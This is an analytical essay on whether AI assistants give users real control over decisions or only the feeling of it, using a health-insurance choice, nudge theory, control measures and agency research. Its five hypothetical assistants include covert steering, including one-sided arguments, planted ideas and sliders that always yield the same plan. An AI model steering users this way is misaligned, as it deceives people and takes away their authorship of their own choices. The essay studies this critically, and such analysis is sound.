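# Should AI assistants preserve actual human control or only the felt sense of it?

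## The question and an example

An AI assistant is a program, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude, that answers questions and carries out tasks in conversation. People use assistants to write, to look things up, and to decide what to do about a job offer, a symptom or a purchase. An assistant that helps with a decision usually influences it, but the person may be sure that she made the decision alone. Whether this matters, and why, is an old dispute about influence and free choice, and AI assistants have made it a practical one.

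Health insurance is a convenient test case. Suppose Ruth, who is self-employed, must choose between two plans for next year. Plan A costs $310 a month, but Ruth pays the first $7,000 of her care each year herself (the deductible). Plan B costs $520 a month, has a $1,500 deductible, and covers more doctors. For simplicity, suppose both plans pay everything above the deductible. If Ruth needs no care, A saves her $2,520 over the year. If she needs an operation that costs at least $7,000, A leaves her $2,980 worse off than B. The two plans cost her the same if her care comes to $4,020.

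Ruth has a bad knee, and no one can tell her whether it will need surgery, so the official advice doesn't settle which plan she should choose. *Questions to Ask Yourself When Choosing a Plan*, a guide from CMS, the US agency that runs the federal insurance marketplace, suggests high premiums and low deductibles for people who expect to need a lot of care, and the reverse for people who expect to need little. It adds that the plan categories have nothing to do with the quality of care. Ruth could sensibly choose A or B, depending on how tight her money is each month and how much she dreads a large bill. The example uses two defensible plans so that, if something has gone wrong, the fault must lie in how the assistant influenced her. If A were plainly worse, a complaint about an assistant that led her to it might just be a complaint about bad advice.

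The setting is realistic. *Almost half of Americans use AI to review health plans* (Casolo, 2026) reports that 48% of more than 1,000 Americans surveyed had used an AI tool to look over insurance offerings. The insurance broker eHealth published the survey, which doesn't show how many of those people followed what they read.

### Five assistants

Imagine five versions of the assistant that Ruth consults. All of them end with her enrolling in plan A.

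The open adviser recommends A and gives its reasons. It then sets out the case for B, including the $2,980 that Ruth stands to lose in a bad year, and leaves her to decide.

The pre-selecting assistant offers no opinion. It shows Ruth a form listing both plans, with A at the top and its box already ticked. The form includes all the details of B, and she could switch to it with one click.

The one-sided assistant tells Ruth, truthfully, that A has the lower premium, that she rarely sees a doctor, and that she could put the difference into a health savings account, which holds untaxed money for medical costs. The assistant makes no comparable case for B and does not mention that it favours A.

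The idea-planting assistant mostly asks Ruth questions, such as how she feels about paying for things she never uses and whether she has seen a doctor this year. It picked those questions because they lead to A, whereas questions about the knee would have led to B. When Ruth says that perhaps the cheaper plan makes more sense, it compliments her reasoning. That evening Ruth tells her sister that she worked it out for herself.

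The last is the slider assistant, which gives Ruth one slider each for monthly cost, fear of a large bill and choice of doctors. She sets them with some care, and the assistant presents plan A as her match, though it would have presented plan A for any setting.

In all five cases, Ruth presses the final button and could have refused, so that fact doesn't help tell the cases apart. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026), a paper on how people direct language models, likewise says that keeping the final choice over whether to use an AI's output does not by itself establish control.

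### Steering, leans and nudges

*Steering*, used here as a neutral term, is influence that makes one choice more likely than another. The open adviser steers Ruth if its recommendation makes her more likely to take A, and so does a friend whose strong view has the same effect. Steering is *covert* when the person does not know that it is happening, which choice it favors or how it works, and could not easily find out.

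An assistant's *lean* is the option it favours in a given decision. Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin use the word this way in *Who's Aligned to Whom?* for an AI agent that favours one of two defensible options. A lean can arise without a plan or a motive. It may be a by-product of the model's training text or an instruction from the company that deployed it, and Ruth would see the same conversation in either case.

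*Choice architecture* is the way options are arranged for the person choosing. Thaler, Sunstein and Balz (2012), in *Choice Architecture*, call whoever arranges them a choice architect and observe that features of the arrangement can influence a decision whether or not anyone notices them. Sunstein (2024) argues that choice architecture is unavoidable, since every menu has to list its dishes in some order and every website has a design. He adds that television viewers are more likely to pick station 2 than station 150, even when switching takes almost no effort. An assistant with no preference between the plans would still have to name one first. It could randomize the order, which would balance the effect across many users, but Ruth would still see one plan before the other.

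The government's own comparison site shows how innocent this can be. According to the CMS guide, the site estimates each plan's yearly cost based on medium use of medical services, unless the shopper changes the setting to low or high. On Ruth's figures, Plan A would look cheaper on the low setting and Plan B on the high one, so the initial setting matters to anyone who doesn't change it. Yet the site needs some initial setting to show an estimate at all.

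A *nudge* is a deliberate use of this fact. *What Is a Nudge?*, an introduction to the idea, gives the standard definition, which comes from Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler. A nudge is any aspect of the choice architecture that predictably changes what people do without forbidding an option or much altering their economic incentives, and it must be easy and cheap to avoid. Putting fruit at eye level in a canteen is a nudge, but banning junk food is not. The ticked box beside plan A is a nudge called a default, the option a person gets if she does nothing. It is less clear whether the one-sided arguments are also a nudge. They influence Ruth through reasons she can examine, which a ticked box does not, but selecting those reasons is also a way of arranging her choice, and it is harder for her to notice.

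### Actual control and felt control

*Felt control*, which psychologists call the sense of agency, is a person's experience or belief that she is bringing about an outcome. *Actual control* is the degree to which the outcome depends on her own priorities and reasons, whether or not she feels in control. Everyday speech and some research don't distinguish the two. *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* (2026) notes that writers on human-computer interaction often use "agency" and "control" interchangeably, so a claim that a design gives users more control may be only about how much control they feel.

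*AI-Mediated Self* (Mun et al., 2026), a review of research on how AI affects people's sense of who they are, draws a similar distinction between material and perceived autonomy. Material autonomy is real authority over a decision and the practical capacity to use it, while perceived autonomy is a subjective sense of freedom. The review lists the erosion of material autonomy and the manipulation of perceived autonomy as separate concerns. Actual control is close to material autonomy but somewhat more demanding. Ruth, for example, has full authority over her insurance when she is using the sliders, but nothing she tells the assistant about her priorities changes the plan it presents.

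Because the two kinds of control can vary separately, there are four combinations, and ordinary life supplies a case of each.

| | **High felt control** | **Low felt control** |
|---|---|---|
| **High actual control** | A cook makes dinner from her own recipe | Doctors treat an unconscious patient by the instructions she wrote in advance |
| **Low actual control** | A pedestrian presses a crossing button at lights that run on a fixed timer | An employee joins the only health plan that her employer offers |

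The slider assistant belongs with the crossing button, but the other four are harder to place. Ruth may weigh the open adviser's two cases against each other, or she may be tired and take whatever it recommends, in which case she has less control than the fair presentation suggests. For the ticked box, the one-sided arguments and the planted idea, the answer depends largely on whether a Ruth with different priorities would have ended up with B, which is roughly what a formal measure of control has to capture. Both kinds of control also come in degrees, which a table with four cells doesn't show.

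### Three answers

One possible answer, the feeling view, is that the felt sense of control is enough. If Ruth believes she chose her plan and is content with it, nothing of value is missing. There are reasons to take this view seriously. Every decision has causes the person doesn't notice, such as the order of a list, an advertisement or a sister's remark. If unnoticed influence were enough to spoil a choice, most choices would be spoiled. The feeling also has effects people care about, since researchers have linked the sense of agency to enjoyment of a technology and to the sense of responsibility for results. But anyone who holds the feeling view must apparently accept the sliders, as long as Ruth never finds out about them.

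The opposite answer, the control view, is that only actual control matters and the feeling is at most a pleasant extra. On this view the sliders are a sham. *Situating Vulnerability* (2026), a proposal for governing human-like AI, leans toward this view in treating the authorship of a decision as the central concern and denying that surface consent is evidence of autonomy. It would have regulators examine the process instead, asking whether alternatives were really available, whether the user's reasons were her own and whether she could have disagreed.

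The view that only actual control matters also faces a difficult case. Suppose an assistant correctly works out Ruth's priorities from her messages and bank statements, then enrols her in the plan that fits them without telling her. The outcome depends on what she cares about, but she had no experience of choosing it, and many people in her place would be furious. Someone who holds this view has to explain why this anger doesn't count against it, or show that control requires Ruth to do some of the reasoning herself.

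A third position is that the feeling should match the facts. On this matching view, it is a fault for people to feel either more or less control than they have. The sliders fail because they make Ruth feel control she lacks. Suppose instead that she is tired of choosing and tells the assistant to pick a plan for her. It picks A and makes clear that the choice was its own. She has little control over which plan she gets, but she knows this, so the case meets the standard. Critics will find that too permissive, because a company could take decision after decision away from people and still meet the standard by being open about it.

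The feeling view accepts the left-hand column of the table, the control view accepts the top row, and the matching view accepts the diagonal from the cook to the employee. No one objects to the cook's case, so the argument is about the other three cells. The views can be combined there. For instance, someone might want people to have actual control and also to be right about how much they have.

### Why assistants raise the question

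Insurance brokers, shop assistants and relatives have always steered people who felt in charge. One difference with an AI assistant is that it can steer far more people. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use assistants in practice, reports that ChatGPT alone had over 800 million weekly users in 2025. A broker who prefers cheap plans affects only his own clients, and the broker down the road may prefer expensive ones. If a million people in Ruth's position consult the same assistant and its bias moves one in ten of them from plan B to plan A, a hundred thousand people change plans. None of them could detect this from their own conversation, because each chose a defensible plan for reasonable reasons.

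Unlike a menu, an assistant can also answer Ruth's doubts as she voices them and put its case in terms of what she said last week. She may well consult it again in the afternoon about something else. *Who's in Charge?* describes assistants that wrote complete scripts for personal decisions about values, which users then seemed to carry out word for word. It also describes users who treated the AI as an authority. *Situating Vulnerability* uses the term "stealth influence" for pressure that looks like care or expertise, so that the user decides without noticing any influence. It warns separately of a slow substitution, in which a person stops working out her own reasons because the system has gradually taken over that work. Professionals may be susceptible too. The analysts whom Herdagdelen and colleagues studied mostly went along with their AI agent's lean, which had been assigned by a coin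 flip.

Developers train assistants partly on human approval. People rate or compare answers, and training makes the kinds of answer they prefer more likely. Ruth can report whether a conversation left her feeling capable and in charge, but not whether her priorities determined the result, because she would need to know what the assistant would have told a woman with different priorities. A rating therefore carries information about felt control and very little about actual control. If people give higher marks to conversations that make them feel in charge, training could strengthen whatever produces that feeling, whether or not they have actual control, even if no one at the company intends it.

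It is unclear how far this has happened, but some evidence suggests that momentary approval is a poor guide. Anthropic, summarising research on conversations with Claude, reports that users tended to rate potentially disempowering exchanges favourably at the time, but poorly when they appeared to have acted on what the assistant told them. These exchanges were a small share of the total and most often involved people who kept returning for guidance on personal and emotionally charged decisions, so the pattern may not apply to someone comparing deductibles. But Ruth, too, can rate the conversation as soon as it ends, months before she learns whether her knee needs the operation.

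## What actual control is and how to measure it

We can use simple arithmetic to turn the comparison between Ruth and a woman with different priorities into a measure of actual control. Philosophers have other accounts of control, some of which conflict with this measure in hard cases.

### Two numbers

Let V be what the user cares about most, either low cost, which favours plan A, or wide cover, which favours plan B. Let L be the plan the assistant leans towards and Y the plan the user ends up with. Suppose researchers send many people to the assistant, set L to A for half of them and to B for the rest, and count how many choose each plan. The table shows the probability that Y is plan A, using invented results.

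| What the user cares about most | Assistant favours A | Assistant favours B |
|---|---|---|
| Low cost | 0.98 | 0.40 |
| Wide cover | 0.60 | 0.02 |

*User control* is the change in this probability when V switches from wide cover to low cost while the lean stays the same, averaged over the two leans. *Assistant influence* is the change in the same probability when the lean switches from B to A while V stays the same, averaged over the two priorities.

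User control = ½ (0.98 − 0.60) + ½ (0.40 − 0.02) = 0.38

Assistant influence = ½ (0.98 − 0.40) + ½ (0.60 − 0.02) = 0.58

When the lean and the user's priority agree, nearly everyone gets the plan that suits them. When they conflict, 60% of people get the plan the lean favors. If the four groups are equally large, 69% of people end up with the plan that fits their main priority, only 19 percentage points more than if a coin toss had decided.

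User control and the assistant's influence can't add up to more than 1, because their sum is the difference between the top-left and bottom-right probabilities, here 0.96. If the assistant's lean is unrelated to what the user wants, an influence of 0.9 leaves her at most 0.1 of control. A study should report all four probabilities, because the averages can hide a difference between the two leans. For example, user control would still be 0.38 if the user's priorities made a difference of 0.76 under one lean and none under the other.

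In *The Concept of Power* (1957), the political scientist Dahl proposed a measure of the same form for power between people. He imagined a student who has one chance in a hundred of reading a certain book over the holidays. If a professor's threat to fail him raises that to 99 in a hundred, the professor's power over the student's holiday reading is 0.98. The number is negative when a request has the opposite effect, as when a father asks his son to stay home and mow the lawn and the boy, who would otherwise have stayed home, goes swimming. Dahl's measure doesn't depend on what the powerful person intends, so it suits assistants, which can lean toward one option without anyone wanting them to. He also warned that there is no valid way to combine power over different kinds of behaviour into one score, so an influence of 0.58 over health plans can't be used to estimate the same assistant's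 influence over votes.

Real studies can set the lean at random, as Herdagdelen and colleagues did with their coin flip, but priorities are harder to randomize. Researchers can ask people what they care about, and they have to ask before the conversation starts because the assistant might change the answer. However, people who put low cost first may also be poorer or healthier than the others, and those differences would also affect the comparison. Participants could instead choose for an invented client whose priorities the researchers assign at random, though such a study would measure how people choose for someone else.

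### How much influence, and what kind

An assistant can have a high influence score and still give excellent advice. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026), participants chose between two virtual index funds, one strictly better than the other. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share of people who chose it by over 20 percentage points, and a chatbot that promoted the worse one cut that share by almost 30. Switching which fund the chatbot promoted therefore moved choices by roughly 50 points, an influence of about 0.5. That figure combines the effect of steering people away from a mistake with the effect of talking them into it. The experiment can't measure user control because everyone presumably wanted the better fund, so V never varied.

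Whether the assistant's persuasiveness strengthens or weakens Ruth's control depends on whether its lean follows her priorities. In the worked example, a coin toss set the lean. A good adviser would instead ask Ruth what she wants and favour the plan that fits, so switching V would also switch L. The probability of choosing A would then be 0.02 when she wants wide cover and 0.98 when she wants low cost. Her priorities would make a difference of 0.96, with the same users and an equally persuasive assistant. If the company fixed the lean at A for everyone, the difference would fall back to 0.38.

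Even a value of 0.96 would not show that the influence was legitimate. An assistant could learn Ruth's priorities by reading her bank statements without permission, or frighten her into choosing the plan that suits her, and the table would look the same. The measure gives only the size of an influence, so judging whether it was acceptable also requires knowing how it worked.

### An intervener who never has to act

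Frankfurt (1969), in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, described a case in which comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise seems to give the wrong answer. He used it to argue against the principle that a person is morally responsible for an act only if he could have done otherwise. A man called Black wants Jones to do something but would rather not reveal this. Black is ready to step in if Jones is about to decide differently, but Jones decides for his own reasons to do what Black wants, and Black does nothing. Frankfurt concludes that Jones is as responsible as he would have been without Black, although he had no alternative. In a version by Fischer (1982), in *Responsibility and Control*, Black is a surgeon who has put a device in Jones's brain. The device would make Jones vote for Reagan if he inclined towards Carter, but Jones votes for Reagan unprompted.

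An assistant could play Black's part without surgery. Suppose it answers neutrally while Ruth leans towards plan A, but argues against plan B if she starts to lean towards B, and always succeeds. Ruth wants a low premium and picks A, so the assistant never argues with her. Everyone who uses this assistant ends up with A, so user control is zero, as it was with the sliders. Yet it seems strange to say that Ruth didn't control her choice when the assistant did nothing to affect it.

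Defenders of the principle have a reply, which *Responsibility and the Ability to Do Otherwise* calls the flicker of freedom. Black's device needs some sign that Jones is about to decide differently, such as a moment of hesitation, and whether that sign occurs is up to Jones, so he has a small alternative. Fischer's answer to a related argument also applies here. The kind of control people care about requires an alternative in which the person acts differently because of his own reasoning, not just one in which something different happens. For example, a woman who wants wide cover would hesitate but still go home with plan A.

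The measure is still worth keeping despite Frankfurt's case. Frankfurt was writing about responsibility, and Fischer, who used "control" to mean the freedom to do otherwise, accepted that a person might be responsible without it. Ruth can have chosen A for her own reasons while using an assistant that would not have let her choose B. The zero describes that arrangement, which is what a regulator or a company testing its product needs to know. Anyone who read only the transcripts of users like Ruth would find nothing wrong, because the assistant steers only the people who wanted the other plan.

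### Responding to reasons

Fischer and Mark Ravizza later developed a notion of control that fits Frankfurt's case, which they called *guidance control*. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) summarises its two conditions. First, the process that led to the act must respond to reasons, so that strong reasons to act differently would have changed the act in a wide enough range of circumstances. Second, the process must be the person's own, which requires her to see that her decisions affect the world and that others may hold her to account for them. Jones meets both conditions because his ordinary thinking led to his vote, and Black's device was a separate process that never started.

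The measure also looks harsh when Ruth tells the assistant to pick any plan it likes, since her priorities may then make no difference to the result. The ownership condition handles this case sensibly. Ruth chose that way of deciding and is responsible for it, just as someone who knowingly settles an important matter by tossing a coin is responsible for doing so.

Guidance control is harder to apply to the idea-planting assistant, which asked Ruth about unused services and avoided the subject of her knee, because the definition doesn't specify where the decision process begins. If the process is only Ruth's own weighing of what came up, it responds to reasons, since a question about the knee might well have changed her mind. It hardly responds to reasons if it also includes the assistant's choice of questions, since the assistant would have avoided the knee whatever her priorities were. Santoni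 de Sio and van den Hoven list psychological manipulation and strong nudging among the influences that a person has reason not to accept as her own. This suggests that the planted idea fails the ownership condition, but only if we first decide that the questions were manipulative.

"Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems" adapts guidance control to machines. The proposal grew out of the debate about autonomous weapons, where many people wanted to keep "meaningful human control" over the use of force but didn't agree on what that meant. The paper argues that having a person in the loop is not enough if she only presses a button when a light goes on. It sets two necessary conditions. The system has to *track* the relevant human reasons, so that its behaviour would change if those reasons changed. It must also be possible to *trace* what the system does to at least one person who can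 understand its abilities and effects and can see that others may hold her responsible for them.

Tracking requires more than getting the right answer. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a program that correctly sorted photographs of wolves and huskies by checking for snow in the background. It would have misclassified a husky in the snow. Similarly, an insurance assistant that recommends plan A to everyone who mentions being self-employed might please most of its users but fail a self-employed woman who badly wants wide cover. Measuring user control also tests for this, because it involves checking what the assistant recommends when a user's priority changes but their job doesn't.

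But the tracking condition doesn't require the reasons to be the user's. A system can meet it by responding to the reasons of its designers or of lawmakers, and the two philosophers accept that a system under meaningful human control may pursue bad goals. An assistant that consistently steers customers to whichever plan earns an insurer most could be under the insurer's meaningful control while Ruth has almost none. One could object that her reasons are the relevant ones when the insurance is hers. That seems right, but the objection depends on a judgement about relevance, so an account of who controls a personal decision has to specify whose reasons count.

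Another difficulty is that Ruth's reasons may not favour either plan. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, argues that such decisions are common and that work on meaningful human control has neglected them. He borrows the philosopher Joseph Raz's example of a person choosing whether to become a lawyer or a clarinettist. Neither career need be better, and it would be odd to call them exactly equal. A system could always score each consideration and add up the scores, but Kozlovski thinks this would sometimes invent a precision that the values lack.

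The measure has the same weakness, since it assumes that every user has one main priority. If Ruth cares about both cost and cover and can't rank them, V has no clear value. Kozlovski discusses an idea of Ruth Chang's that suggests what control could mean here. Chang holds that when options are on a par, a person can commit herself to one and so give herself a reason to prefer it. Such choices are part of how people shape their lives. If that is right, an assistant that tips an undecided user towards A hasn't overridden any priority, but it may have made a commitment in the user's place. Kozlovski also worries that someone who sees good reasons on both sides will be less likely to contest a recommendation. The assistant could hand such decisions back to the user, but if they are as common as he believes, it would often have no recommendation to make.

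### Counting options and counting decisions

Researchers who study artificial agents use a measure called *empowerment*, which does not depend on priorities. It is the most information that an agent's actions can carry into its later situation. Formally, it is the maximum of I(action; later state) over all the ways the agent might choose its actions, where I is mutual information in bits. An agent that can reliably bring about any one of n distinguishable results has an empowerment of log₂ n bits. Ruth has one bit with two plans and a working button, and would have about 4.9 with 30 plans.

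Empowerment is useful for detecting when options disappear or buttons stop working. The slider panel on its own gives Ruth no empowerment over her plan, because every setting leads to A. But she can still turn A down and enrol in B, so she has one bit of empowerment over the decision as a whole, and the same holds for the other four assistants. Empowerment doesn't detect an influence that leaves every option open and changes only which one she takes. In the worked table, too, every user could pick either plan, so each had one bit of empowerment. Yet if both priorities and both leans are equally common, the plan a user ends up with carries only about 0.11 bits of information about what she cared about.

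Another approach is to count who makes the decisions. Anthropic had a classifier list the meaningful decisions in coding sessions with Claude and attribute each one to the user or the assistant. On average, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of those about how to do it. These figures describe the division of labour well, but they are a poor measure of control. A client who tells her builder that she wants three bedrooms and a south-facing kitchen makes very few of the decisions, yet may get exactly the house she wanted. Counting decisions this way would also probably attribute the choice of plan A to Ruth because she proposed it, even though the idea-planting assistant had led her there.

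### Power that no one uses

So far the question has been what determines a choice. Political philosophers in the republican tradition (unrelated to the American party) ask who could interfere with it. On Philip Pettit's account, a person is unfree if someone else has a power to interfere in her choices that she does not control, even if that power is never used. Freedom in this sense is *non-domination*. *The Power to Nudge* (Schmidt, 2017) calls the uncontrolled power "alien control" and explains it with an example of Pettit's. A man who wants to eat less sugar gives his partner the key to the candy cabinet, on the understanding that he can have it back at 24 hours' notice. His partner interferes with what he eats, but on terms he has set, so he remains free. If he couldn't get the key back, he would be unfree even if his partner always left the cabinet open.

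Suppose the company behind Ruth's assistant can change its lean at will, by retraining the model or adding a line to its instructions. It has never done this, and the assistant has always favoured the plan that fits the user. Ruth's priorities make a difference of 0.96, and she has no complaint about the result. On Pettit's account she is still under the company's power, because she gets the right plan only as long as the company chooses not to change the lean. The two-number measure captures part of this, since an assistant influence of 0.58 is the difference that switching the lean would make, whether or not anyone ever switches it. It doesn't show who can switch the lean or who could stop them.

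A person can control a power without actively intervening. Schmidt borrows Pettit's example of a rider whose horse is already going the right way. She can leave the reins alone and still be in control, because she would pull them if the horse turned. The comparison also fits the company. For Schmidt, the worry about alien control concerns deliberate influence, and a lean that came from the training text by accident imposes no one's will on Ruth. But once the company discovers the lean, could easily remove it, and keeps it because it is good for business, the company is in much the same position as the rider.

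Schmidt was writing about government nudges, which critics had argued are too hard to detect for citizens to control the officials who use them. He replies that it is enough if a watchful person can spot a nudge and understand its purpose with reasonable effort, and that people can control nudges indirectly, through elections, courts, the press and public interest groups. Companies' nudges are typically neither transparent nor under democratic control, since companies rarely explain their marketing and face more pressure from shareholders than from customers. Schmidt concludes that people who fear alien control should often want more public nudging. For instance, a government could require stricter default privacy settings or put traffic-light labels on food whose packaging makes it look healthier than it is.

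Liberals who define freedom as the absence of actual constraints will object that an unused power has taken nothing from Ruth. Another objection is that the view makes almost everyone unfree, since her doctor and her sister could mislead her too. But the doctor answers to a licensing board and the courts, which exercise some control on Ruth's behalf, and the sister influences one person, whereas a company can change the lean for millions of users at once. Being able to switch to another assistant gives Ruth some control if she can detect a lean and compare it with the alternatives, but a single conversation doesn't allow this. Knowing about the company's interest may not be enough either. In the experiment by Greubel and colleagues, the chatbot was just as influential when participants saw it as a bank's, with the bank's interest disclosed.

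Non-domination is best treated as an addition to the measure of control, because a user can have a lot of control now without any protection against losing it later.

### What a final veto is worth

Many products ask users to approve the result as a way to address concerns about control. How much control this gives them depends on what happened before the approval screen appeared.

Suppose an assistant narrows down Ruth's options by asking for her limits. She would like to pay no more than $450 a month, and she couldn't easily find more than $3,000 for a medical bill. Neither plan meets both limits, because plan A has a $7,000 deductible and plan B costs $520 a month. If the assistant asks about the monthly cost first, it rules out B and presents A as the plan that remains. If it asks about the largest bill first, it does the reverse. Ruth has the same priorities in both conversations, answers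 honestly and can veto the result, but the order of the questions decides which plan she gets to approve. To use the veto well, she would have to realise that her first answer had removed a plan she might have preferred.

With more options, the veto sets a minimum standard. If Ruth would accept 12 of the 30 plans on the market and takes the first acceptable one she sees, an assistant that shows her one plan at a time can steer her to any of the 12. Her veto protects her from the other 18, which is worth having, especially if some of them are terrible, but it gives her no say among the 12. And if every refusal means another half-hour of questions, she will probably start accepting plans she would have turned down at the beginning.

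AI systems can control the agenda in this way by shaping which alternatives reach human decision-makers. Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, count this among the main ways that AI can reduce people's collective power to decide. The military faced the problem earlier. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* explains that putting a human operator in the chain of a weapon system is too loose a requirement. The operator often has little time and incomplete information, the system's presentation of that information can bias her, and people tend to accept what an automated system proposes. Giving her more time and information would defeat much of the purpose, since commanders use such systems to decide faster.

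Responsibility can shift to whoever sets the options. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven recall a well-known philosophical case in which a captain tells a man called Jim to choose one prisoner to be shot, or else all of them will die. On the reading they cite, responsibility traces back to the captain, who designed the choice, even though Jim selects the prisoner. Choosing an insurance plan is far less serious, but in both cases the person who makes the final choice may have had no part in setting the options.

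A company can test whether its users' veto has any effect. A very high approval rate is ambiguous, because the assistant may be proposing what users want or users may have stopped checking its proposals. The company could recruit volunteers, record their priorities, and have the assistant propose a plan that conflicts with those priorities. Volunteers who are using their veto will mostly reject the plan.

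## How the feeling of control arises and why it can be wrong

People who approve a plan on a final screen usually feel that they chose it. Haggard (2026), in *Sense of Agency*, treats that feeling as the product of causal inference rather than a direct reading of what caused the choice. The brain uses the signals it has to work out whether an event was the person's own doing. The inference can be wrong, so a person may feel that she did something she didn't do, or do something and feel that it merely happened. Some patients with frontal lobe damage have an extreme form of the second error called anarchic hand syndrome, in which a hand reaches for nearby objects and the patient experiences the movement as involuntary.

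### Predicting the result of a movement

The comparator account began as a theory of how the brain controls movement. When Ruth moves her mouse towards the button for plan A, her brain sends a command to the muscles of her arm. It also sends a copy of that command, the efference copy, to an internal model, which predicts what she will see and feel as the arm moves. The brain then compares this prediction with the signals that arrive. She experiences the movement as hers when the two match, but the feeling weakens when they differ, for example because the pointer lags or drifts off course.

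Experiments with distorted feedback support this. *The experience of agency in human-computer interactions* (Limerick, Coyle and Moore, 2014) cites a study in which people moved a cursor with a joystick while the experimenters bent the cursor's path. Once the deviation passed 50 degrees, participants attributed the movement to someone else.

Haggard points out that the account has a gap, because a perfect match produces an output of zero and it is hard to see how the absence of a signal could give anyone the positive experience of having done something. The account is also limited for a decision like Ruth's, because the comparison tests only whether her click did what she expected and contains no information about why she wanted plan A. The form responds normally to her final click whichever of the five assistants she used, so the comparison comes out the same.

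### Inferring authorship from a thought

In *Apparent Mental Causation* (1999), Wegner and Wheatley proposed that people infer that they caused an event in much the same way as they infer that one billiard ball moved another. If someone looks at a tree on a windless day and twice thinks that a certain branch is about to move just before it does, she begins to feel that she is moving it. For this feeling to arise, the thought has to come shortly before the event (priority) and match it (consistency), and there must be no other apparent cause, such as someone else shaking the tree (exclusivity).

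On this account, the thought need not have caused the act. Something else may have caused both, and the person would still feel in control. The idea-planting assistant closely fits this description. Its questions bring the cheaper plan to Ruth's mind and she then picks it, but the questions don't look like the cause of her choice. With the open adviser, she can see that the recommendation, and not only her own thinking, may have caused her choice. If the account is right, Ruth may feel more in control with the assistant that hides its preference, although the open adviser probably gives her more actual control.

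Timing is an obstacle to applying the theory this way. Wegner and Wheatley estimated that an act feels willed only if the thought comes no more than about 3 to 30 seconds before it, whereas people may take days to choose insurance. But Wegner and Wheatley also accepted that people sometimes claim to have intended things they could only have understood afterwards.

People can also feel less control than they have when someone else appears to be a possible cause of their actions. In one experiment, students tried to answer easy yes-or-no questions for another person by sensing tiny muscle movements in his fingers, which rested on top of theirs. He was working for the experimenters and couldn't hear the questions. The students answered 87% of them correctly, yet gave him 37% of the credit.

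Many researchers now combine the two accounts. Limerick and colleagues describe a view called cue integration, in which the brain uses both movement signals and information about the situation, and gives more weight to whichever is more reliable. The movement signals from a click carry almost no information about who chose a health plan, so inference from thoughts and circumstances probably matters more for that kind of decision.

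### An immediate feeling and a later judgement

Felt control includes both a *feeling of agency* and a *judgement of agency*. The feeling is an immediate background sense of doing something, which people tend to notice only when it fails. The judgement is the conclusion a person reaches about who caused a result. Researchers measure the judgement by asking for a rating, and they usually measure the feeling indirectly, through an illusion about time called *intentional binding*.

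Haggard and two colleagues introduced the method in 2002. Participants pressed a key while watching a rotating clock hand and heard a tone 250 milliseconds later. They then reported where the hand had been when they pressed the key or, in other blocks, when they heard the tone. On comparison trials, the key press or the tone occurred alone. When the press caused the tone, people placed the press slightly later and the tone slightly earlier, so the interval seemed shorter than it was. The interval did not seem shorter when the movement was passive. Many later experiments skip the clock and ask people to estimate the interval.

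Results from this method suggest that the brain uses both prediction and later inference. Haggard reports that when a key press was very likely to produce a tone, people perceived the press as later even on trials without a tone, so predicting the tone must have been enough to cause the shift. When the tone was less likely, the shift appeared only on trials with a tone, so the tone had changed when the press seemed to have happened.

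It is less clear that binding measures agency. *Working with an Online Artificial Partner Enhances Implicit and Reduces Explicit Sense* (Le, Burke and Bayliss, 2026) summarises the reasons for doubt. Some experiments have found the same shortening in chains of cause and effect that involve no intentional action. One experiment found similar binding for voluntary and involuntary movements, though a later study found otherwise. Binding may therefore reflect a perceived causal link, whether or not anyone intended the effect. A difference in binding between two well-matched conditions is better evidence about agency than binding alone.

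The method also works only over intervals from a fraction of a second to a few seconds, so it couldn't measure Ruth's sense of control over a surgery bill that arrives in June because of a conversation in November.

### Control that people feel but don't have

In *The Illusion of Control* (1975), Langer defined the illusion as expecting to succeed more often than the real odds justify. She predicted that features of games of skill, such as choice and involvement, would produce it in games of chance. In one study, she let some people choose a one-dollar lottery ticket and assigned tickets to others. When she later offered to buy the tickets back, the choosers wanted $8.67 on average and the others $1.96. Clark and Wohl (2021) describe another of her studies, in which people received their ticket either piece by piece over several days or all at once. On the day of the draw, they could exchange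 it for a ticket in a lottery with obviously better odds. Of those who had received their ticket over several days, 64% kept it, compared with 32% of the others.

The result about choice has held up badly. *the illusion of the illusion of control* (2015), a post on a statistics blog, quotes a 1995 article by Kühberger and colleagues, who tried to replicate Langer's finding and a similar one in four experiments and failed each time. In *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?* (2021), Klusowski, Small and Simmons ran 17 experiments with 10,825 participants. Choosing rarely made people feel more likely to get the result they wanted, unless it actually made that result more likely. In the exceptions, some participants seemed to believe already that certain options were luckier, and chose those. Langer's prices may also have had little to do with control, since someone who refuses to sell her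 ticket may simply dread seeing it win for someone else.

A related finding has fared better in replications. Langer and Roth reported that people who were right several times at the start of a guessing game came to believe they could influence or predict chance events. FORRT's *Heads I win, tails it's chance*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists one successful replication with a smaller effect than expected and one with mixed results. Early success may therefore produce false confidence more reliably than the mere act of choosing does.

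Wegner and Wheatley tested their theory on 51 students. Each student moved a board mounted on a computer mouse together with a partner who was secretly working for the experimenters. The cursor travelled over a picture of about 50 small objects, and the two were supposed to stop it every 30 seconds or so. On four trials, the partner forced the cursor to stop on a particular object, such as a swan. The student heard the object's name through headphones 30 seconds, 5 seconds or 1 second before the stop, or 1 second after it. Students then rated each stop on a scale from having allowed it to having intended it. They reported more intention when they heard the word 1 or 5 seconds before the stop than when they heard it 30 seconds before or 1 second after.

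But the students had their hands on the board throughout, so they could reasonably have thought each stop was partly their own. The experiment shows that a well-timed word can change how people judge an ambiguous joint movement, but not that they believed they had made the stop alone. In a later study, summarised in *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act*, Wegner and two colleagues removed this ambiguity. Participants in smocks kept their arms at their sides while an experimenter behind them reached through the sleeves. They reported some control over the experimenter's arms, especially when they heard each instruction before the arms moved. The result supports the theory, but it isn't an independent replication because it comes from Wegner's own group.

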